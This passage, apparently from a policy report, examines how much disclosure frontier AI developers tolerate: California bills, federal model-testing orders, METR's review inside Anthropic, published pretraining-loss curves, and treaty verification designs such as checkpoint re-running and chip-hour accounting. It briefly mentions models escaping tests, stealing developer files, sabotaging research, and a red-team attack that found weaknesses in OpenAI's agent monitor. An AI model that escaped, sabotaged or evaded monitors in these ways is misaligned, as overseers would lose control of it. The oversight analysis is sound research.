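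That definition would probably cover the Hugging Face hack. It would not cover a model that stole its own developer's files, sabotaged its developer's research, or escaped onto the internet without attacking anyone. Those are the accidents a company could most easily keep secret. But the word "could" in the definition would remove the need to wait for a death or a billion dollars of damage.

OpenAI's request is better evidence of the disclosure it can tolerate than its compliance with SB 53, because OpenAI proposed the new duty voluntarily. The request also concerns unreleased models, which developers guard closely. But a duty that also bound Anthropic, Google and Meta would disadvantage OpenAI less than disclosing alone, and OpenAI had a reputation to repair that August. As Constantin describes the proposals, they would have made developers monitor their own models more carefully, but did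 not include outside audits or reporting of training compute.

### The state's case for outside testing

California's government soon wanted more than OpenAI had offered. In September Newsom issued an executive order that convened four experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and regulation at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted them and the Office of Emergency Services, and published its recommendations on 18 November.

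The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the proposed changes. The state, instead of each company, would set baseline safety standards. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, report more kinds of incident, and maintain verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The government would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

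The announcement justified this by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The new position was less of a reversal than it may seem, because Newsom had said in 2025 that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", a remark that Americans for Responsible Innovation quoted against it.

Independent testing during training would expose much more than anything SB 53 requires. A tester who examined a model every few weeks would learn roughly when the run began, how quickly the model was improving and, months before release, what it could do. This information would be very valuable to a competitor. The tester might not need the weights or the training code, because many tests require only sending the model questions and reading its answers. Verifying a shutdown procedure would be more intrusive, since someone would have to inspect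 the systems that run the model.

Oversight of self-improvement would also be sensitive, because the state wants transparency about how far companies have automated their own research, and disclosing that would come close to revealing how fast they expect to progress. Anthropic has already shown some internal data on this to METR, an evaluator it chose, but a company has more control over its exposure when it picks the evaluator than when state rules require it to accept one.

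California has begun to set up a profession of independent AI auditors. SB 813, which Newsom signed in 2026, creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law by itself requires a frontier developer to give an auditor access.

The recommendations are not law either. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that safety advocates welcomed them and that Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation. California has already dropped mandatory audits twice, through Newsom's veto in 2024 and the amendments of 2025. A new bill would make developers argue about outside testing for a third time, and OpenAI would have to say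 whether the stronger law it asked for in August includes such testing.

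## Disclosures US developers chose to make in 2025 and 2026

US developers have already allowed some outside testing that no law required. These voluntary choices are better evidence than compulsory filings of how much exposure developers can tolerate, because a developer usually gains only goodwill, credibility or influence over policy by volunteering.

Developers also choose which facts to disclose, to whom and when. A company has more reason to publish a chart of its models' progress when they are improving quickly than when they have stalled. Voluntary disclosures are therefore poor evidence of how companies would cope with disclosing bad news.

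### What federal agencies can examine

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, access to major new models for testing before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the agreements did not provide for any public account of the tests and did not include all the leading developers.

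On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued a broader invitation in Executive Order 14409, which deals mainly with cybersecurity. He asked developers to let federal agencies examine "covered frontier models", which the agencies identify with classified tests of hacking ability. Participating developers give the agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and help choose those partners.

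The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer gives a model to its partners on 1 November and to everyone else on 1 December, officials could start testing on 2 October, 60 days before a rival could buy access. Leading labs released major models about every 49 days in 2026, so if every release qualified, officials would have access to a given lab's next model about three-fifths of the time.

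Executive Order 14110 had required developers to report their plans for training runs. Under the new order, officials see a model that is nearly ready for release, so they learn much more about what it can do but little about what the developer will train next.

The word "access" doesn't specify how much a developer hands over. Officials could send questions to a model running on the developer's servers, but the developer might then be able to read the classified tests. Running the model on government computers would avoid that problem, but the developer would have to supply the weights. It is unclear which method the agencies use. The Congressional Research Service expects that participants may also face more probing questions about architecture, training data and red-team results.

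The protections are equally hard to judge. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. It left the details to a framework that the White House said on 3 August it had completed. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials had not disclosed the document, the test metrics or a starting date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It is also unclear which developers have submitted models under the framework, so for now the order is better evidence of what the government wanted than of what companies would accept.

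The order's history adds a little evidence. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that an earlier draft would have imposed a mandatory 90-day review and given the government formal authority to evaluate models. On 21 May, Trump postponed signing it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the postponement followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and from technology leaders. Trump said he worried that the draft could weaken America's edge. A 90-day review is nearly twice as long as the usual gap between a leading lab's releases, so companies had ample reason to object to the wait even if they did not mind officials seeing their models.

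The signed order rules out mandatory licensing, in a clause quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Still, developers may be less free to decline a voluntary review than that clause suggests. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Other developers could reasonably conclude that a voluntary review was safer than a surprise order.

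On 29 September, six companies also signed White House commitments that include independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Meta had refused the EU code and xAI was suing California. Their signatures are weak evidence of a change of attitude, because a "morally binding" promise is easy to make and a company can still decline to answer an auditor's questions. It would be stronger evidence if Meta or xAI showed an auditor its internal records.

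### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic has gone furthest in showing its records to an outsider. Its main reviewer has been METR, the nonprofit evaluator that asked the Commerce Department for stronger security in 2024. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its own assessment of whether its models might commit sabotage.

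Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The access included the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Developers often hide this text from customers, partly because a rival could train a model on it. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses.

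In May 2026, METR judged that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Three months later, Anthropic invited METR back and gave it wider access. This second invitation is stronger evidence of tolerance than the first, because Anthropic by then knew how METR was likely to use what it saw and could have stopped cooperating.

The new assessment was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

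*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic gave it access to. The list includes measurements from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and from reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for good answers. It also includes the compute used in each area of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. METR therefore saw compute figures, plans and unreleased test results, which developers guard. The list does not mention weights, training code or the data mixture.

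METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as high. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Some of METR's findings reached the public without the data behind them:

| Subject | What METR examined | What the public learned |
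|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Compute used in each area of training | Growth in compute does not explain the acceleration |
| Models' abilities | Benchmark scores for unreleased models | Scores on a combined index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 |
| Limits on progress | Anthropic's data and METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks | METR found none; Anthropic redacted the analysis |
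| Speed of research | The private version of Anthropic's August risk report | The public version understated the acceleration |

The first row matters most for a limit on training compute. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR was able to "confidently" rule out growth in compute as the cause. METR could say this publicly while the compute figures stayed inside Anthropic, so someone who trusted METR could learn the answer to a question about compute without seeing the figures.

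### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR kept the right to say that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

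So Anthropic treated the same evidence as safe to show a few METR employees but too dangerous to publish. Anthropic evidently thought that a leak would be very damaging but that METR was unlikely to leak. It had some reason to trust METR, which in February 2026 described a system of six confidentiality levels. The strictest level limits facts about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models only by code names.

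On 31 August, while its staff were still working at Anthropic, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Its work at Anthropic continued for another two months, so Anthropic evidently tolerated some risk of a leak.

Under this arrangement, readers have to take much of METR's judgement on trust. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are. But other researchers can't repeat an analysis of numbers that only METR has seen, and METR reported uncertainty and disagreement among its staff about what the evidence meant.

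Anthropic may have kept some information private for reasons other than protecting its methods from rivals. In the public version of its August risk report, it wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a less certain statement from the private version: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

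The difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" was of little use to a competitor, but it mattered to people judging whether Anthropic was keeping its safety promises. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic may have left out the caveat for brevity, since its central estimate was just under two. Even so, a firm that controls redactions can use them to protect its reputation as well as its methods, and the public found out about the omission in this case because METR had read both versions.

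Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, five days after METR's reports appeared, it stated that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The disclosure was only partly voluntary, because Anthropic chose to go public but securities law penalises companies that mislead investors. Anthropic's willingness to publish the conclusion doesn't mean it would publish how it reached it. Rapid progress is also welcome news to many investors, though it may alarm other people.

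Anthropic has said it wants more of this kind of scrutiny. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements. According to Chan and Huamani, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also supported the idea of giving independent evaluators access like an employee's. If both companies do this, they will accept continuous exposure to outsiders, which would be much harder to manage than an 11-week visit that a developer can prepare for and decide not to repeat.

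### OpenAI and Anthropic publish their loss curves

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), giving rivals a direct view of its progress. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to compare their models by this measure and base shared safety standards on it.

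The usual definition of the loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where N is the number of tokens in the test text and p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity is e^L, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and the company expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms averaged over tokens, the model's typical probability for the correct next token (the geometric mean) rose from 37 per cent with GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent at a loss of 0.76. It would reach 50 per cent at 0.69.

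A competitor can use such a record to forecast OpenAI's progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models in the record for METR. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, OpenAI would need between five and six months to get from 0.76 to 0.69:

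0.07 ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.45 years

At the older rate, it would take more than three years. Signatories of the EU code confidentially give the AI Office a forecast of their progress, whereas OpenAI has published enough for anyone to make a rough one. OpenAI also included an internal model alongside its released ones.

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern. Companies rarely describe an exposure as harmful and accept it anyway, so this is some of the best evidence that OpenAI can tolerate others knowing its general rate of progress.

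The record also reflected well on OpenAI. Some people had wondered whether pretraining was reaching its limits, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as evidence that it was not, calling their release "great and rare transparency". If the loss had stopped falling in 2025, OpenAI might have been less willing to publish it, because doing so would have worried investors and encouraged competitors.

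OpenAI withheld what a rival would need to copy the improvement. The curve shows when each model appeared and how well it predicted the test text, but not how much compute it took, what data went into it or which techniques produced the improvement. A competitor can learn from the steep fall in 2026 that much faster progress is possible, but would still have to work out how to achieve it. The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase, so other developers can't score their models on it unless OpenAI shares the code.

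Anthropic replied 12 days later, when Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that labs rarely share this kind of data. The two companies' losses are directly comparable only if both measure their models on the same text, because some text is easier to predict. The curves show how quickly each company is improving on its own test, but a reader can't safely conclude from them that one company is ahead.

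Neither curve covers reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considered this a serious weakness in any limit based on loss. Such a limit would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers to do more reinforcement learning instead. The omission also makes the disclosure easier to tolerate, since a developer can publish its loss and keep secret how much it gains from reinforcement learning.

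The quick reply fits the argument by Kolt and colleagues that developers hesitate to disclose when their rivals do not. Anthropic had shown METR pretraining data during the autumn, but published a loss curve only after OpenAI had. It is unclear whether the curve was among the evidence that Anthropic had redacted from METR's report a month earlier. If it was, Anthropic changed its mind within weeks about what it could safely publish, and the main change in the meantime was that OpenAI had published a curve of its own.

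### Compute and data remain private

These disclosures followed a decline in openness about more basic facts, which the Foundation Model Transparency Index recorded between 2024 and 2025. The loss curves do little to fill the gaps the index found on training compute and data. Anthropic's published measurements include how it allocates its compute, but an allocation need not reveal the total, since a company that used 60 per cent of its compute for training could have one data centre or 20.

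Developers have a commercial reason to publish a falling loss or a rising benchmark score more readily than a compute total or a data mixture. The first two advertise a model, while the others mainly help rivals. Compute and data figures also impress customers less, because most customers care how well a model works, not how many operations it took to train.

However, the index counts only what companies make public, so it misses the kind of openness that has grown most. A developer that publishes nothing about its training compute may still let an evaluator read the figures, as Anthropic did with METR. Those 11 weeks are more relevant than a low transparency score to whether developers could tolerate checks on a compute limit, although Anthropic chose the reviewer and could redact what it published.

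## Whether accepting a regulator means accepting a treaty inspector

Anthropic chose METR and could have declined to invite it back. A treaty inspector would come even if the developer objected to the choice, and might report to a rival government. The inspector would also have to verify figures that regulators have mostly accepted without checking. What the inspector would need to learn determines how much the existing disclosures show about whether developers could tolerate such an inspection.

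### What verification proposals ask for

Baker and colleagues would have companies declare which large computing clusters they own and what they do with them. The declarations of use would include model weights, training code, training data and records of what customers asked the models. An inspector would then have to establish that:

- each declared use happened as the company described it;
- the declared models, data and code comply with the agreement;
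- the known clusters did no other large piece of work;
- nobody has a large hidden cluster.

Normally, the developer would load the weights and code into a sealed system that runs agreed tests and gives out little more than a verdict, so no inspector would read them. One design is a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers in a building that both sides guard. The inspector supplies and secures the machines so that the developer can't rig the tests. The developer controls the outer room, searches people on their way out, and may need metal shielding to block radio signals.

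Scher and Thiergart's proposals have three goals: finding the world's AI chips, showing that known chips are not performing a large training run, and confirming that test results come from the model the developer claims. Inspectors could start checking chips immediately by visiting data centres, counting the hardware and installing cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes physical inspection as ready for use, but says it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring.

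Existing disclosures cover some of these needs and miss others:

| What an inspector may need | Closest existing disclosure | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|
| Location, ownership and capacity of large clusters | Reports to the US Commerce Department in 2024 | Yes, but only to the home government |
| Training compute of a model | EU documentation form and notification | Yes, to within about 30 per cent |
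| Parameter count and general architecture | EU documentation form | Yes |
| Results of safety tests | EU model reports; SB 53 summaries | Partly; regulators mostly rely on the developer's account |
| Plans for large training runs | US survey of 2024 | Partly; one round of answers |
| Private interviews with staff | Whistleblower channels in the EU and California; METR's interviews at Anthropic | Partly; no regulator holds them routinely |
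| A count of chips on site, with cameras | None | No |
| Records of what every chip did | METR's access to Anthropic's compute figures | No regulator has them |
| Weights, training code and data in a sealed system | None for training | No |

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a regime that would need only the facts in the upper part of the table: total compute, type of architecture, parameter count and completed safety tests, along with limits on where and how the developer offers the model. Signatories of the EU code already prepare most of this for the AI Office. A treaty that relied on declarations alone would therefore require developers to disclose little new information, though to a new recipient. But few proposals rely on declarations alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and seven include on-site inspectors.

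### Developers had little choice about filing

Most developers filed because a law required it, so their compliance shows only that they expected refusal to be worse for them. It is still the right kind of precedent for predicting how they would behave under a treaty already in force, because a treaty would also apply to them through national law. A government that had signed one could make inspection a condition of running a large data centre, and a developer would again have to choose between complying and giving up the business.

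What AI developers disclose to regulators is a poor guide to whether they would let a treaty come into force. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that in the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Drug companies were already giving their own government detailed data on their products and letting its officials into their factories, but this did not mean they would accept treaty inspectors.

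The main American chemical trade association, by contrast, supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit commercial plants. The convention also lets a state demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and that state can't refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no state has yet used this right, so nobody knows how a company would react to the most intrusive kind of visit. The two industries show that companies can accept a domestic regulator and either support or oppose international inspectors, so AI developers could comply with every existing law and still campaign against a treaty.

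### The inspector may answer to a rival state

Responses to the US survey went to the developers' own government, and most foreign developers who file in Brussels come from a country allied with the EU. A treaty inspector could be much less friendly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty under which a technical body would pass all the information it received to both the United States and China, so that each could make its own assessment. The body's staff would face criminal penalties for leaks, but China would still receive everything the body learned about American developers.

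This raises the expected cost of exposure by orders of magnitude. The hypothetical firm discussed earlier would lose $10 billion if a competitor learned its secret, so a 0.1 per cent chance of a leak from a regulator meant an expected loss of $10 million. If a rival government lawfully held the secret, and there was a one-in-five chance that it would pass the secret to a company at home, the expected loss would be $2 billion.

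A firm's own government may object to a treaty inspector before the firm does. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, which they see as vital to national security. Scher and Thiergart expect that in some futures a model's code and weights would be among a state's most sensitive information, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. The government could then forbid the disclosure even if the developer were willing to accept it.

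The best reply is to give the inspector less information. If the technical body receives only a verdict from a sealed system, it can't pass on anything more. The exposure would also be mutual, so an American developer would gain some assurance about its Chinese competitors. Baker and colleagues point out that even the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Satellites can already photograph large data centres under construction, although they can't easily show which ones are for AI.

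In September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). They also began a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). A developer's incident report might therefore reach a rival state in some form. But the government would decide what to send, unlike in an inspection, where the inspector would decide what to ask.

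Chinese developers would have to accept inspectors too, and they already file with their own regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under the country's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. If officials inspect the service, the company must explain the source, size and type of its training data, its rules for labelling the data, and how the algorithm works. The officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Much of the assessment concerns forbidden content, and under a technical standard from 2024, companies were to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and test how the model answers prohibited questions. The measures do not specifically require companies to disclose training compute, and they exempt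 models that a company does not offer to the public in China. Chinese developers can therefore tolerate telling their own government a good deal about data, but this is weak evidence of how they would treat an American inspector. The training-data summaries that DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent published for the EU are better evidence, though they contain little detail.

The rival-state objection is therefore fairly weak for the location of clusters and a rough compute total, because rivals can find out much of this anyway. It still applies almost in full to weights, training code and unreleased models, because no disclosure described so far showed any of these to an official from a rival state, and the reply to the objection depends on sealed systems that developers have hardly tried.

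### Coarse figures and late ones

An inspector enforcing a cap on training runs needs to know about a run before it passes the cap. The EU form comes after release, and its compute figure may be off by 30 per cent. The notification for large models can arrive early in a run, but it gives a single estimate rather than a running total.

In the earlier example, a developer trains a 500-billion-parameter model on 15,000 H100 chips for 88 days, using 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP a day. If a treaty capped training runs at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer reported monthly, it could add 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP between reports, almost a third of the cap. With weekly reports, it could add 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 7 per cent of the cap.

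An inspector can accept a coarse figure if the developer stays well below the cap, so negotiators could reduce the exposure by choosing a cap that few permitted runs would approach. They have no similar way to make late reports acceptable. Frequent reports during a run show when it began, how fast it is going and roughly when the product will appear. Anthropic let METR see figures of this kind. The trade associations did not ask the Commerce Department to drop training plans from its quarterly rule, though they did ask for fewer reports, and the rule never took effect. Some developers can evidently tolerate timely disclosure to a reader they trust, but none has had to sustain it for an official.

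### One compute total, declared and then proved

The largest difference between a regulator and an inspector is that the inspector has to find out whether the declaration is true. To declare its compute, the developer in the example sends one number. To prove that number, it might do the following:

1. During training it saves regular checkpoints, which are copies of the model's current weights, so that they divide the run into 10,000 segments. It sends the inspector a hash of each checkpoint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file.
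2. After the run, the inspector picks some segments at random, in a way the developer can't predict.
3. The developer loads the starting checkpoint, the training data and the code for those segments into a trusted cluster.
4. The cluster repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint.

*SciCheck* (2026) works out how many segments the inspector needs. If the developer fabricated a share s of them and the inspector draws k, the chance that the fraud escapes is at most

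(1 − s)^k

If 10 per cent of a run is fabricated, repeating ten segments would leave up to a 35 per cent chance of missing the fraud. With 29 segments, the chance falls below 5 per cent, because 0.9^29 ≈ 0.047. Repeating 29 of the 10,000 segments would take 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.3 per cent of the compute used in the original run. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100 chips working at 40 per cent of peak speed would finish in just under four days.

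The check takes little computing but exposes a lot about the model and how it was trained. Each starting checkpoint is a full copy of the partly trained model, which would be about a terabyte at two bytes per parameter. The 29 segments would also contain about 44 billion tokens of training data. If the developer had shuffled its data evenly through the run, that sample would reveal the proportions of the whole mixture very precisely. The trusted cluster would therefore hold the weights, training code and data mixture, which developers have left out of every filing so far.

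Even this would not be enough to enforce a cap. A developer that breaks a cap will declare less training than it did, and re-running the declared segments shows only that those segments took place. *Training Witnesses* (2026) partly addresses this by checking that the records form an unbroken chain from the model's initial state to its final checkpoint. A developer that trained past its declared total couldn't pass off the resulting model as the declared one, but it could still keep that model in-house or train a second one in secret.

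To rule that out, the inspector has to account for the chips' time. Baker and colleagues give a formula for the number of chip-hours that a declared run explains:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieved. The inspector should assume a high value, since a developer that was cheating would run its chips as efficiently as possible. In the example, the cluster was busy for 31.7 million chip-hours. At 50 per cent utilisation, the declared run would have needed only 25.3 million of them. The other 6.4 million could supply a further 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would bring the model's total to 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP and put it over the cap.

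An honest developer whose chips ran at 40 per cent would therefore look as though it might have cheated. To clear itself, it would have to explain why its code was no faster, and efficient training code is one of the things it most wants to hide. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector could review the code once while measuring the chips' power use, and afterwards check only that the power use still matches. The inspector would still see the code, but for less time.

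Other techniques would reduce what the inspector holds. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes and timestamps all data entering and leaving a data centre. The inspector keeps the hashes, and the developer must later show that its declared work matches them. Checks that only query the finished model would be easier to accept, but *OVIG* (2026) explains that they can't establish how the developer trained it. Cryptographic proofs could in principle confirm the training without revealing anything else, but for large models they still take too much computation for routine use.

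The arrangement then depends on the system staying sealed. Baker and colleagues cite a count of 55 vulnerabilities reported in 2024 in the Intel and AMD technologies that protect data during computation. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. A trusted cluster is less exposed to such flaws because it relies more on guards and walls than on the chips' own defences, but nobody has run one for a treaty. The nearest trial is a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. The pilot shows that a leading developer was willing to try the approach for testing a model, but testing exposes much less than repeating the model's training.

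If a check gives an ambiguous result, the inspector may also ask for more information. Baker and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses that starts with a request for clarification and moves on to closer investigation and more detailed test output. In one of the last steps, inspectors read the code themselves. A developer that agreed to sealed checks would be accepting some chance of this happening, and no regulator's file shows that it could tolerate that.

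### Rules that need fewer secrets

A treaty could avoid much of this by limiting something easier to see, such as the amount of computing power a company owns. Inspectors would then have to find and count chips but would not need to know what the chips did. Baker and colleagues note that such a rule needs no declarations of use. Developers reported the location and capacity of their clusters to the Commerce Department in 2024, so their main new exposure would be to inspectors on site.

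Scher and Thiergart instead favour wiring chips into small groups of, say, 128, with only slow connections between groups. The chips could still answer customers' text questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would check the cables and watch through cameras without seeing any code. However, connections slow enough to prevent training might also prevent the chips from serving images or video, so a developer could lose revenue in exchange for keeping its code secret.

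Limits on research would require developers to accept far more exposure than a cap on training runs would. Scher cites a finding that developers could have worked out about half of the innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Inspectors couldn't detect work on that scale by counting chips. The paper's 28 possible mechanisms therefore include full-time auditors inside companies, monitoring software on researchers' computers and advance registration of research plans. An AI system might also screen all of a company's code and report only suspected violations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a precedent for such auditors and has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The closest comparison among AI developers is METR's 11-week stay at Anthropic, which was by invitation.

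### Harmless facts in combination

A developer may be comfortable disclosing each of several facts and still lose a secret when someone combines them. OpenAI has published how its models' pretraining loss fell over time, but not how much compute each model took. If a rival obtained the compute totals from a treaty file, it could estimate how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods, and then judge whether to spend heavily on finding those methods.

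A sealed system also addresses this objection well, since it can combine the facts internally and release only the answer. One yes-or-no verdict each quarter adds up to 40 bits over ten years, while the weights of a 500-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, take up 8 trillion bits.

But a few bits can reveal a number. Suppose an inspector knows that a model's compute is between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and can choose any figure and ask whether the compute is above it. Each answer can halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. After seven answers the inspector would know the compute to within about 2 per cent, much more precisely than an EU filing requires. The agreement would therefore have to fix the questions in advance as well as limit the answers.

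The sealed system also can't hide what inspectors see on site. Someone who visits a data centre every month can tell when the company is expanding, because they see new chips arrive. Baker and colleagues would have the developer's staff accompany inspectors throughout, as in nuclear arms control, and would restrict interviews to agreed subjects. With those precautions, the danger from combined facts looks manageable for a narrow treaty. The danger grows with every kind of fact that negotiators add, and existing regulators have given little guidance on it because each holds only some of the facts.

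### A short record without known leaks

No developer appears to have complained publicly that Commerce, the AI Office or California leaked its filings, but this is weak evidence that leaks are rare. By the same formula as for spot checks, if the chance of a leak is p per company per year, the chance of n company-years without one is (1 − p)^n. Fifteen companies filing for one year would have a 5 per cent chance of no leaks even if p were 18 per cent. To rule out a leak rate of 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the 15 companies would need about four years without a leak.

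The calculation also assumes that every leak becomes known. A government that stole a developer's filing, or a competitor that received it, would have strong reason to keep quiet. The AI Office sent its first formal requests only in August 2026, so it has held sensitive answers for only a few months.

Supporters of inspection can point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors states have admitted to nuclear facilities for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the rule that the agency must take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". Nuclear operators, however, seldom compete on secrets that would fit on a hard drive. Officials' clean record so far gives some reason to trust them with AI developers' compute totals, short descriptions and test results. But a treaty body whose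 machines held the weights and training code of several leading developers would attract much more capable thieves than the AI Office's files do now.
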